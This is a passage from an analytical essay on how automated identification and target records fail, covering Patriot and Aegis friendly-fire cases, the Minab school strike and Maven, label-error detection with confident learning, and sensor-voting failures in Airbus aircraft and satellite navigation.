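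McCarthy's most useful observation is that the battery depended on a single source of identification. The crew believed that Mode 4 was enough to identify friendly aircraft, and battalion headquarters may have believed the same when it let the battery work alone. Relying on Mode 4 and letting the battery work alone were both defensible as long as Mode 4 worked. An auditor who examined only the classifier would miss this dependence, because the software was the same in batteries with full communications and in the one without.

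Some of his reasoning is weaker. He treats Mode 1 as a double-check on Mode 4, but it might not have been one if both lost power together. He also writes that the Tornado was making a combat landing, staying high and then diving steeply towards the runway. That would explain why it was classified as a missile, but the official summary mentions only a descent that followed the published speeds and heights.

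The two also differ on how to fix the criteria. The board wanted them much tighter, while McCarthy warned that they could also become too narrow. His warning is fair, since criteria fitted closely to the expected missiles will miss an unexpected one. Neither account reports how many friendly flight paths met the old criteria or how many missiles a tighter version would have missed, and both numbers are needed to choose a setting. Running recorded tracks through both versions could have provided them.

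The board was also poorly placed to get the criteria changed. It made 12 recommendations, and none of the five in the Ministry of Defence's summary would change the classifier. In those five, the board asked for research into the Tornado's IFF, better coordination of airspace, and British liaison officers to follow up any American action. The RAF's commander-in-chief added a compulsory IFF check after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. These measures were sensible, but they dealt with failures in the identification source and left any changes to the American software up to the Americans.

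### The F/A-18, April 2003

On 2 April 2003, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, The Register reported. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot had wrongly classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

The Board's public summary does not include the F/A-18's IFF transponder history, and its full report is classified. If the aircraft sent a valid reply and Patriot received it, the ballistic missile label was a harmful override. If Patriot received no reply, the classifier filled a gap, as with the Tornado. If a reply was attached to the wrong track, the case was a lost identification. All three possibilities fit the public facts, so those facts do not prove that Patriot ignored a friendly signal.

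Even the classified files may not explain exactly what caused these incidents. The Defense Science Board acknowledged that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes. Its list of briefings includes a March 2004 "additional assessment" of the F/A-18 shootdown, so experts were evidently still working on it eleven months after the event. The Board also counted a third incident, in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

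There seems to be no published official finding yet on what identification was available when F-15Es were lost over Kuwait in March 2026, so that case can't be classified either.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board stressed that Patriot operated in an unusual environment, with far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. During the 30 days of the war, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Board put the ratio at 4,000 friends to one enemy, although its figures give about 4,600. It counted 60 Patriot fire units in the theatre (its breakdown adds up to 62) and estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If every unit had seen every sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million sightings. With that many sightings, even a very rare failure would be likely to result in a friendly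 aircraft being shot down.

Patriot's record on friendly fire looks very good or very bad depending on the denominator. Two shootdowns in 2.5 million sightings is one in about 1.2 million, and two in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500. But US units made only 11 engagements in all, and Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calculated that 18 per cent of them were against friendly aircraft. Hawley also noted that earlier operational tests had already shown the system misclassifying tracks.

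None of these figures measures the classifier's error rate, because they leave out every time Patriot labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile but the crew held fire or the label changed before they could act. An auditor could learn far more about the classifier from those near misses than from two shootdowns.

Using the 4,000-to-1 ratio as a prior also requires care. It counts ballistic missiles, but the battery mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, and the Defense Science Board's public summary contains no count of those. The ratio is also an average over a month and a whole theatre. The ratio of friendly aircraft to missiles would be far higher near a busy air base on a quiet night, and could be much lower during a missile attack on a defended site.

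The Board considered Patriot a substantial success against its intended targets. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas, and the Board was confident that eight engagements succeeded and judged that the ninth probably did. This record gives some support for building a system to react quickly, but nine is a small sample. A system that engaged only three-quarters of such missiles would still engage all nine about 8 per cent of the time.

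The Board judged that the largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control. McCarthy similarly wanted crews trained to recognise and overrule misclassifications. Neither remedy helps much when a crew has no other information about the aircraft, which was roughly the position of the battery that shot down the Tornado.

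### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Gettysburg ran air defence for the group of ships around the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea while Houthi forces in Yemen were firing drones and anti-ship missiles at the group. In December 2025, the US Navy released its 152-page investigation of the shootdown with many of the conclusions blacked out. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe the report in detail.

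The group launched strikes on Yemen at about 5 p.m. UTC on 21 December. Gettysburg had not helped plan them. Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9. The Houthis hit back sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised Gettysburg's captain. For part of the night, Gettysburg had to reduce its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having radar trouble.

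As aircraft returned to the carrier, observers on Gettysburg came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed. Two Super Hornets were still in the air, and Gettysburg's crew had them labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly". Between 11.25 and 11.26 p.m. the ship fired a missile at each. The first jet's pilot and weapons officer ejected before the missile destroyed it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

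The aircraft should have been identifiable in at least two ways, by IFF and over Link 16, but both were unreliable. Link 16 participants broadcast their own position and identity. An outage of the link had ended more than two hours before the shots, so the outage alone can't explain the missing labels, but investigators found that the link's performance had been noticeably degraded for weeks. They also mentioned a fault in the position and identity messages.

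The IFF faults are the most revealing part of the investigation for anyone auditing a classifier. TWZ quotes watchstanders, the sailors on duty at the consoles, describing several intermittent faults. The IFF picture was sometimes stale, which presumably means it had stopped updating. Sometimes Mode 5 replies did not appear on the display. IFF also failed to correlate with the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that merges radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks. A friendly jet could therefore reply correctly and still appear on the shared picture as a track with no identity.

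This suggests that the identification was lost, but if the correlation software received the Super Hornets' replies and rejected them at a gate, that would count as an override by discarding. The published accounts lack details that an audit would need. They don't describe the mechanism, establish whether the two jets' replies reached the ship that night, or make clear whether the combat system or a person changed "unknown" to "anti-ship missile".

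The people at the consoles did not know that the IFF was failing. Air Force Times quotes the investigators as blaming "expectation and false belief" that it and Link 16 were working. This is a serious error, because a missing reply is evidence of a missile only if the ship would have received a friend's reply. In the earlier Bayesian example, a missing reply raised the probability of a missile from 11 to 71 per cent. If the ship's own equipment is losing every reply, the probability should stay at 11 per cent, but a crew that doesn't know about the fault will still raise it to 71.

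The belief that every friendly aircraft had landed would have had a similar effect. It amounts to setting the prior probability that an aircraft is friendly close to zero, and little later evidence can overcome such a prior.

At 11.25, at about the time of the shots, the group's lawyer noticed blue (friendly) tracks on what others had identified as an anti-ship missile, according to Air Force Times. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch still did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. It isn't clear when the blue first appeared, or whether Gettysburg's own displays showed it. If they did, this was also a failure to act on a correct identification.

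The investigators concluded that, despite the faulty equipment, the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him. TWZ quotes them as calling the decision neither "responsible" nor prudent, while Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* has "reasonable" instead of "responsible". They also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. The Navy relieved him in January 2025.

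This finding concerns a person's judgement and doesn't explain how the aircraft came to be labelled as they were. An organisation that looks no further than the captain's judgement could leave the software unchanged. The Navy did not do this, but its public summary could give the impression that it did. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, a crew that failed to speak up forcefully, and poor cohesion in the group. It does not mention IFF or software.

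The training problem was real, as Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group. But on the day of the release, an unnamed officer told reporters, including TWZ, that the Navy had found the IFF interoperability fault "across the board", on other ships as well as cruisers, and was working to fix it. The Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis, these ships' combat system.

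That claim comes from a press briefing, and nobody has published the technical findings behind it. If it is right, the fault could in principle have been found on any of the affected ships before Gettysburg fired. Gettysburg's own crew had often seen the symptoms, but reports of the failures were not passed properly up the chain of command. An auditor who asked crews on several ships how often their IFF picture disagreed with their shared tracks might have found the pattern. A fault on many ships also removes the safeguard of asking a second ship to confirm a track, because that ship could be missing the same reply.

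### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the ship's recordings that the combat system had correct data showing the airliner climbing and sending a civilian IFF code. Crew members had reported that it was descending and that it had sent a military code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

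The error on Vincennes lay in what crew members told one another, not in a classifier overriding an identification, so better software for weighing IFF replies would not have corrected it. The case also shows a risk of giving operators more control, the remedy that the Defense Science Board chose for Patriot, because operators can mislabel tracks that the software has right as well as correct its mistakes. Investigators could trace the error to the crew because the recordings kept the data that the ship received separate from the crew's descriptions of it.

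## Outdated target records and the tools that challenge them

After the Vincennes shootdown, investigators could compare the crew's reports with the data the ship's equipment had just received. They cannot make the same comparison for a building, because its identity usually comes from a database entry that may be years old by the time of the attack.

### How a target record is made and how it ages

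The main American database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual input. The Defense Intelligence Agency is responsible for both MIDB and its planned replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). The military now uses both systems, but the switch to MARS is years behind schedule, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 still treats MIDB as the authoritative source.

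To create a record, analysts study satellite pictures, intercepted signals and informants' reports, then enter what they believe the site is. The regional command uses such records to build its target list, which military lawyers examine. According to former officials cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), people review the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they commonly ask for a computer-vision check that compares pictures taken at different times. Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence.

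MIDB holds both the target lists and the no-strike lists. Checking one against the other won't reliably catch a school recorded as a barracks, because the same mistaken entry puts the school on the target list and keeps it off the no-strike list.

Nobody seems to have published how quickly target records go out of date. If one military site in 500 changed to civilian use each year, about 14 entries in a list of 1,000 military sites would be wrong after seven years without rechecking, and about 39 after 20 years. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that targeting data for places such as Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s. In 2017, intelligence staff began updating several thousand outdated North Korean targets. Updating the critical information alone took them more than a year, even with new satellite images.

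A crew that doubts an IFF reply can send another query and may get a different answer, but querying a database again returns the same entry. The entry's author may have been wrong, and its several dates are easy to confuse. For example, a reviewer in 2025 might approve an entry that an analyst wrote in 2014 from a picture taken in 2013. The record then looks new, but the evidence is 12 years old. Auditors should judge a record's age by the date of its newest evidence, not its last review.

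An entry is also copied from the database to a target list, then to a planning system and a strike order. If a planner, a lawyer and a commander each read a copy and approve it, their approvals add no evidence about what the building is. Treating those approvals as confirmation is the same double counting that occurs when one air-defence unit repeats another's radar track.

### The school at Minab

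On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls differ. The news outlet Drop Site counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to the presenter of an NPR interview, WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* gives more than 150, including at least 123 children, and the Los Angeles Times gives nearly 200. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story, reports that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 and that there has been no final count.

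The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so its findings are known only from press accounts, which rely mostly on unnamed officials. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* cites a New York Times report of 11 March that the inquiry had preliminarily found the United States responsible, and treats outdated targeting data as part of the reported findings. Investigators submitted their work in April. In mid-October, The Straits Times reported that senior officials intended to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way.

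The school stood on land that had once been inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The wall between the school and the compound was built some time between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The Times of Israel's *UN mission* describes a report by the UN fact-finding mission, which found that the school had been operating since 2016. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that by about 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly painted structures and a football field.

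An American analyst noticed changes at the site and wrote a note about them in 2019, people familiar with the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times. The analyst used a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official targeting database, and the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

Old images may not fully explain the misidentification of the school. The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used images about seven years old, which The Free Press Journal says did not show the school. But commercial images from early 2019, seven years before the strike, already showed the football field. The official images may have been older than reported, or too poor to show the changes. The changes may also have been visible without anyone recognising a school, in which case newer images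 might not have helped.

The target record was wrong, and the targeting process did not correct it before the strike. No public account describes software overriding a correct identification. It is disputed whether any software was used to judge what the building was, so it is unclear whether a classifier missed the error or only people did.

The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. If so, the missiles went where planners sent them, and the error was in the identification. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school, but the passages he quotes describe recklessness. The mission found that US forces knowingly ran a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building, which is different from knowing it was a school. The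 White House and the State Department rejected the report.

The UN report cites civil society organisations' view that outdated intelligence was part of the most likely explanation, so it is only partly independent confirmation. 24 Chasa's *Мисия на ООН*, a Bulgarian account relaying Reuters, adds that the United States had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was present and did not verify it sufficiently. If this is true of the school, planners had another reason to strike, and correcting the old record might not have stopped them. The claim about the commander needs confirmation, since officials' accounts of the Pentagon inquiry attribute the error to the site record.

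### Human data failure or overreliance on AI

The dispute centres on the Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir. It combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite imagery, and lets military staff plan strikes in a single program.

Albergotti reported in March that people, not AI, were to blame. Former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign told him that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and that a fixed compound like the one at Minab would have been on a list people had compiled over decades. He argued that an internet search could have prevented the strike, and noted that Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings. Later reports about the analyst's remark support his view that people were to blame. The remark was lost years before the campaign, so Maven's role in the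 campaign can't have caused that failure.

In September, Bloomberg published a reconstruction, based on accounts from more than two dozen current and former officials, that put more weight on the software. Investigators found that some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, preparing target lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, but much of the work took minutes with Maven. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

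There were also fewer people to catch mistakes. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the Minab site, according to The New Indian Express, citing Bloomberg. If a proper review takes half an hour, 1,000 targets take 500 hours. Working 50 hours a week each, ten people could finish in one week, but one person would need ten weeks.

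Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software was at fault. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but people familiar with its Pentagon contracts also said that the government is responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users can come to expect more of an AI system than its contract provides, The Free Press Journal reports. If that happened at Central Command, staff were relying on a check that nobody had agreed to perform.

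But the statement is about responsibility and does not establish what staff saw on their screens. If Maven displayed the site as a naval facility without the date of the underlying image, it could have encouraged staff to trust the record even while working as designed. Maven's part in choosing the target is also unclear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. No public evidence shows whether the school was one of them.

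Both readings can be right, since human failures explain why the record was wrong and reliance on Maven may explain why nobody caught the error in the last days before the strike. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme, told Albergotti that there was a risk of becoming too reliant on machine outputs. He also said later, according to The Decoder's summary, that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

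To show that reviewers would have caught the error without Maven, the inquiry would need evidence that using it led them to skip a check, such as comparing old and new pictures. People had already reviewed the building several times without correcting the record, so they might well have missed the error again without the software.

### Auditing a tool that re-reviews records

After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to rule the target out, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. The feature also flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The same person said it had already found some anomalies, according to Zee News. This is slight evidence that it works, because any tool that flags enough records will find some anomalies. As far as is publicly known, Palantir has not released a test of the feature.

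A flag alone does not override a target record, because the record stands until someone acts on the flag. If the software automatically removes flagged sites from the target list, it overrides the record in favor of not engaging.

An auditor would want to know how far the tool's judgement depends on the record it is supposed to test. A tool that reads "naval facility" in the database before it examines a picture may interpret a painted yard as a parade ground. The auditor can run the tool on the same current picture with the label hidden, with the label "naval facility" and with the label "school". If the answer changes with the label, the tool is relying partly on the record.

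The Los Angeles Times mentions automated checks against public sites such as Google Maps, and says the Pentagon introduced an AI effort along these lines in June. Such checks help because a public map is a separate source from MIDB. But the map may also be out of date, and an enemy who knows about the check could list a barracks as a school.

Each flag should include the supporting evidence and its date. The tool should also flag any record for which it finds no recent evidence. Without the dates, a reader can't tell whether "No change since 2019" means that someone compared new pictures with old ones or that nobody has looked since 2019.

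False flags use up reviewers' time. In the earlier illustration, 14 of 1,000 records are wrong. Suppose the tool catches 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the correct ones. It then raises about 60 flags, 11 right and 49 false. The tool is still worth using, because reviewing 60 records at half an hour each takes 30 hours, while reviewing all 1,000 would take 500. But reviewers who reject four flags out of five may start rejecting them without looking closely.

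The three errors that the tool missed are much harder to find because they are among 940 unflagged records. An auditor who checked 100 of those at random would find no errors about 71 per cent of the time, and might wrongly conclude that the tool misses nothing. A better test uses old records that later turned out to be wrong, together with the pictures available at the time. Minab should be among them, but passing that case proves little, because Palantir built the capability after the strike and may have designed it with that strike in mind.

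Finally, an auditor has to check what happens to each flag. It needs to reach someone with the authority to remove the target, and the target should stay on hold until that person decides. If the flag was right, the correction has to reach the main database and every copy, or the old label will reappear in the next target list. If a reviewer rejects the flag, the reason should stay with the record. The 2019 remark was in effect a correct flag that led to no correction, and a tool that writes its flags into another unlinked system could repeat that failure faster.

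### Finding wrong labels with confident learning

Palantir has not published how its re-review works. Machine-learning researchers have more openly tested methods for a similar problem, in which some labels in a large collection are wrong and there are too few people to recheck them all. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2021) sets out a well-known method of the same name, which looks for records to which a classifier assigns a different label with unusually high confidence.

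Suppose a database contains 1,000 pictures of buildings, 900 labelled "barracks" and 100 labelled "school". The method starts by splitting the records into, say, five groups. It trains a classifier on four groups and uses it to predict the labels in the fifth, then repeats this until every record has a prediction. Each prediction therefore comes from a classifier that was not trained on that record.

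The method then sets a threshold for each label:

t_j = the average of p(j | x) over all records x labelled j

Here p(j | x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to label j for record x. Suppose it assigns "school" an average probability of 0.60 across the 100 records labelled "school", and "barracks" an average of 0.90 across the records labelled "barracks". These averages become the thresholds, so the threshold is lower for "school", where the classifier is generally less confident.

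Next, the method compares each record with the thresholds. A building labelled "barracks" that scores 0.65 for "school" and 0.35 for "barracks" passes only the "school" threshold, so the method counts it as a probable school with the wrong label. A building that scores 0.55 for "school" and 0.45 for "barracks" passes neither threshold, so the method leaves it out of the count, even though its score for "school" is slightly higher. If a record passes more than one threshold, the method uses the label with the highest probability.

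The counts also give an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Suppose 800 of the 900 "barracks" records pass a threshold, and 20 of those 800 count as probable schools. Scaling up to all 900 gives 900 × 20 / 800, or about 22 mislabelled schools. One version of the method then ranks the "barracks" records by how far the probability of "school" exceeds that of "barracks", and sends the top 22 to human reviewers.

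In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied confident learning to ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. They paid online workers to check flagged labels, with five workers for each label. On average, 51 per cent of the flags were right. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong, a figure that leaves out errors the method did not flag.

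The share of flags that the workers confirmed varied widely between datasets. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they confirmed 2,916 of 5,440 flags, or 54 per cent. In MNIST, a much cleaner collection of handwritten digits, they confirmed only 15 of 100. When fewer labels are wrong, a larger share of the flags tends to be false, so a tool that does well on a neglected database may look much worse on a recently updated one.

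Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by Using Pre-Trained Language Models*, fine-tuned a language model on text data and ranked records by how badly its predictions fitted their labels. This simple method outperformed more complex ones. They also found that mistakes made by people were harder to detect than artificial ones, so an audit that plants random wrong labels in a target database would probably overstate the tool's accuracy. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had several language models judge existing labels together and found a substantial number of errors in established text datasets.

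None of these studies used target records, where errors are probably harder to detect. Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends on what the object is, not on the particular record. But a school inside a former military compound is more likely to be recorded as a barracks than a school on an ordinary street, and it also looks more like a barracks. If the database lists most such schools as barracks, the classifier will learn to label them that way and won't flag the errors.

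The other difference is that a target label has to match the building as it is now. An ImageNet label only had to match its photograph, so the workers who checked the dataset could settle most cases by looking at the photograph. An outdated "naval facility" label still matches an attached picture of the compound taken before the wall was built, so confident learning has no mismatch to detect.

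## Rejected sensor and identity data in aviation, driving and medicine

A check that only detects disagreement will pass an outdated label that matches an outdated picture. A similar weakness contributed to the loss of an airliner in 2008, when two frozen sensors gave matching readings. Civil accident reports often describe the exact rule that software used to accept or reject a reading, in far more detail than the public accounts of Patriot or Aegis.

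### Two frozen sensors and one working one

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If the angle gets too high, the wings stall. Airbus airliners measure the angle with three small vanes on the fuselage, and the flight-control software lowers the nose when the aircraft gets too close to a stall.

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan in France, killing all seven people on board. The French investigation agency, BEA, published its findings in *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010), and the aviation writer James Albright reproduces many of them. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed the aircraft without covering its angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into sensors 1 and 2 and froze at cruising altitude, so both vanes stuck at almost the same angle, 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. These were normal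 readings for cruise, and the monitoring system gave no warning.

The aircraft was at the end of a lease, and the crew had to check several systems before returning it, including slowing down until the stall protection cut in. The software calculated the minimum speeds on the pilots' displays from the measured angle of attack. Because that reading was stuck, the displayed minimums fell as the aircraft slowed. The crew waited for the stall protection, which could no longer work. The stall warning sounded at 99 knots and about 2,900 feet, although the manufacturer's manual called for this check at around 14,000 feet. The crew lost control, and the recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

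That warning came at close to the correct angle, so investigators concluded that sensor 3 was working. The stall protection stopped working even though this correct reading was available. Investigators did not report that the computers had rejected sensor 3, so this is not a proven override.

Another clue didn't depend on comparing the three sensors. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. The two figures differed, and a message to check the weight appeared, but the crew did not notice it.

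On an Airbus A321 that left Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board, software rejected the one sensor that disagreed with the other two. The manufacturer's analysis, included in the *Interim Report* (2015) of the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), found that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen at about 4.5 degrees. The flight computers compared each reading with the average of all three and rejected any sensor whose reading was too far from it. If the third sensor correctly read 1.5 degrees, the average would be 3.5. The frozen sensors would then be 1 degree from the average and the working sensor 2 degrees from it, so the working sensor would cross the limit first.

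The aircraft also went into a dive on that flight, but the dive began before the rejection and so had another cause. As the aircraft sped up, the angle at which the protection cuts in fell to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the software pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The computers rejected the third source, the working sensor, about a minute after the autopilot went off. Until then they had used it only for comparison, because they calculated the angle from just sources 1 and 2 while both were available. An auditor who found the rejection in the log might blame it for the dive, even though the working sensor had never influenced the calculation.

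The commander stopped the descent but had to keep pulling back on the stick for most of the next hour. Technicians on the ground suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. They could work this out because an automatic message had given them all three readings, including the one the computers had rejected. The crew switched off the second air-data unit. Because the computers had already rejected the third, this put the aircraft into a control mode without the faulty protection, and it flew normally again. The manufacturer later examined the sensors and found nothing that would explain a blockage, so without the recorded values there would have been little evidence of what had happened.

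Voting among three sensors works well when they fail independently. If each one fails on 1 flight in 100,000, two will fail together on about 3 flights in 10 billion. But if 1 failure in 100 has a cause that also disables a second sensor, such as careless washing, the rate rises a thousandfold, to about 3 in 10 million. A shared cause can also disable every sensor. EASA's *Airplane Flight Manual* (2012), a European safety directive, describes an A330 on which all the angle-of-attack sensors became blocked during a climb. A US Department of Transportation rule has since required A320-family aircraft to have new flight computers that are better at detecting several blocked sensors at once.

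Two batteries that both label a track as a missile may be using the same stored description of a missile. An auditor of a target classifier should therefore check what agreeing sources have in common, and test what happens when two of them are wrong in the same way.

### False spikes on Qantas flight 72

Seven weeks before the Perpignan crash, an Airbus A330 had the opposite problem. Its computers acted on false readings from one sensor source although the other two were right. Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia on 7 October 2008 when its nose dropped abruptly, throwing people who were not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight upset* (2011) explains how the computers came to act on the false readings.

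The flight computers read three angles of attack 25 times a second. For most measurements they used the median of the three values, but for this one they used the average of sensors 1 and 2. The designers had a good reason. Sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage, and when the aircraft slips sideways, both can be wrong in the same way and outvote sensor 1. Two checks protected the average:

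- If any reading differed from the median by more than a set limit for over a second, the computers rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight, without telling the crew.
- If reading 1 or 2 differed from the median by more than a set limit, the computers kept using the last valid value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted one new average without comparing the three readings or limiting how fast the value could change.

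A spike that lasted less than a second was too short to trigger the rejection, but it started the 1.2-second hold. If a second spike was present when the hold ended, the computers included it in the average. According to the manufacturer's simulation of the first dive, the computers averaged a false reading of 50.6 degrees with a true one of 2.3 and got about 26. They responded as though the aircraft were close to stalling and moved the elevators 10 degrees nose-down. For almost two seconds, the captain's pull on the stick had no effect.

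This was a missed correction, because the software let a wrong value stand. It also began with misidentified data. The air-data unit had probably given the value of one measurement the label of another, as if it had sent out a height labelled as an angle, and it marked the result as valid. Attaching a genuine friendly IFF reply to the wrong track is a similar error.

Airbus had designed the rule to handle readings that jumped, drifted or spiked once, and it did so very effectively. Reviews, a safety assessment and simulations in the early 1990s all missed the case of two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Searching for it would have taken little simulation time. At 25 readings a second, a spike of up to a second can have 25 different lengths, and a second spike can start at any of 50 moments in the two seconds after the first begins. That makes 1,250 combinations for a spike of a given size, or about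 an hour of simulated flight at three seconds each. But somebody first had to think of varying the timing, which is easier in hindsight.

Flying the aircraft was a very slow way to find the flaw, which was known to have led to a dive only this once in more than 28 million flight hours. The air-data unit had already produced the same kind of spikes on the same aircraft in September 2006. The airline's history for each unit left out reported faults that had not led to the unit's removal. Airbus later redesigned the rule so that bad data from any one unit could not affect it, according to a separate safety notice by the ATSB (2011).

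For a target classifier, the equivalent test varies when a bad input arrives and how long it lasts, especially around the moment when the software starts using a rejected source again. If a classifier ignores a transponder for ten seconds after a garbled reply, the auditor should check how it handles the first reply after those ten seconds.

### Excluding a satellite

The Airbus computers selected from three readings of the same angle. Detecting a wrong measurement is harder for a satellite-navigation receiver, because each satellite gives it a different distance. The technique is called fault detection and exclusion.

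A satellite navigation receiver must solve for its three position coordinates and its clock error, so it needs at least four satellites. Any four distances will fit some answer perfectly, so a receiver using only four satellites can't detect an error. A fifth satellite lets it detect that something is wrong, and a sixth lets it identify the faulty satellite.

The receiver finds the position that best fits all the distances and calculates how far each measured distance is from the one that position implies. It combines these gaps, called residuals, in a test statistic:

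T = Σ (rᵢ / σᵢ)²

Here rᵢ is the residual for satellite i, and σᵢ is the typical size of the error in the measured distance to that satellite. The sum is closely related to the squared distance that trackers use for gating. If all n satellites are healthy and the errors are normally distributed, T follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 4 degrees of freedom.

The designer sets the threshold from the rate of false alerts that users will tolerate. With six satellites there are two degrees of freedom, and the chance that noise alone pushes T above a threshold h is e^(−h/2). Allowing one false alert in a million tests requires an h of 27.6. The designer then works out how large a fault must be for the receiver to miss it no more than, say, one time in a thousand. At this threshold, the fault must be large enough to give T a value of about 68 without noise. If the designer accepts one false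 alert in a thousand tests, the threshold falls to 13.8 and the noise-free value of T to about 45. The receiver then catches smaller faults but raises a thousand times as many false alerts.

The position error caused by a missed fault depends on where the satellites are. In some arrangements, a faulty satellite shifts the calculated position a long way but leaves only small residuals. A receiver can calculate in advance the largest position error that could go undetected with the satellites now in view, and warn the user if that error would be too large for the task. The warning means that the check is currently too weak to rely on, not that anything has gone wrong.

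To find the faulty satellite, the receiver recalculates T with each one left out in turn. Suppose T is 100 with all six satellites. It falls to 2 without satellite 3 and to 9 without satellite 5, but stays above 40 when any other satellite is left out. With five satellites, the threshold for one false alert in a million is 23.9, so leaving out either satellite 3 or satellite 5 gives an acceptable fit. Satellite 3 is the better guess. If the two were equally likely to fail, the odds that satellite 3 is the faulty one are e^((9−2)/2), or about 33 to 1, which leaves about a 3 per cent chance that the receiver excludes the wrong satellite.

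In a wrong exclusion, the receiver discards a good satellite, keeps the bad one and then passes its own test. The user gets a wrong position without a warning, just as with a missed fault, so the designer should count wrong exclusions towards the limit on missed faults. If no satellite stands out clearly enough as the faulty one, the receiver should report that its position is unreliable instead of choosing one to exclude.

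Auditors can apply the same approach to a classifier that drops one of several conflicting sources. They should test it on cases where the bad source is known and count separately how often it drops the bad source, drops a good one or makes no choice. A single "conflict detected" rate would hide these differences. They should also check whether the classifier can report that it has too few independent sources to cross-check them.

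### The pedestrian in Tempe

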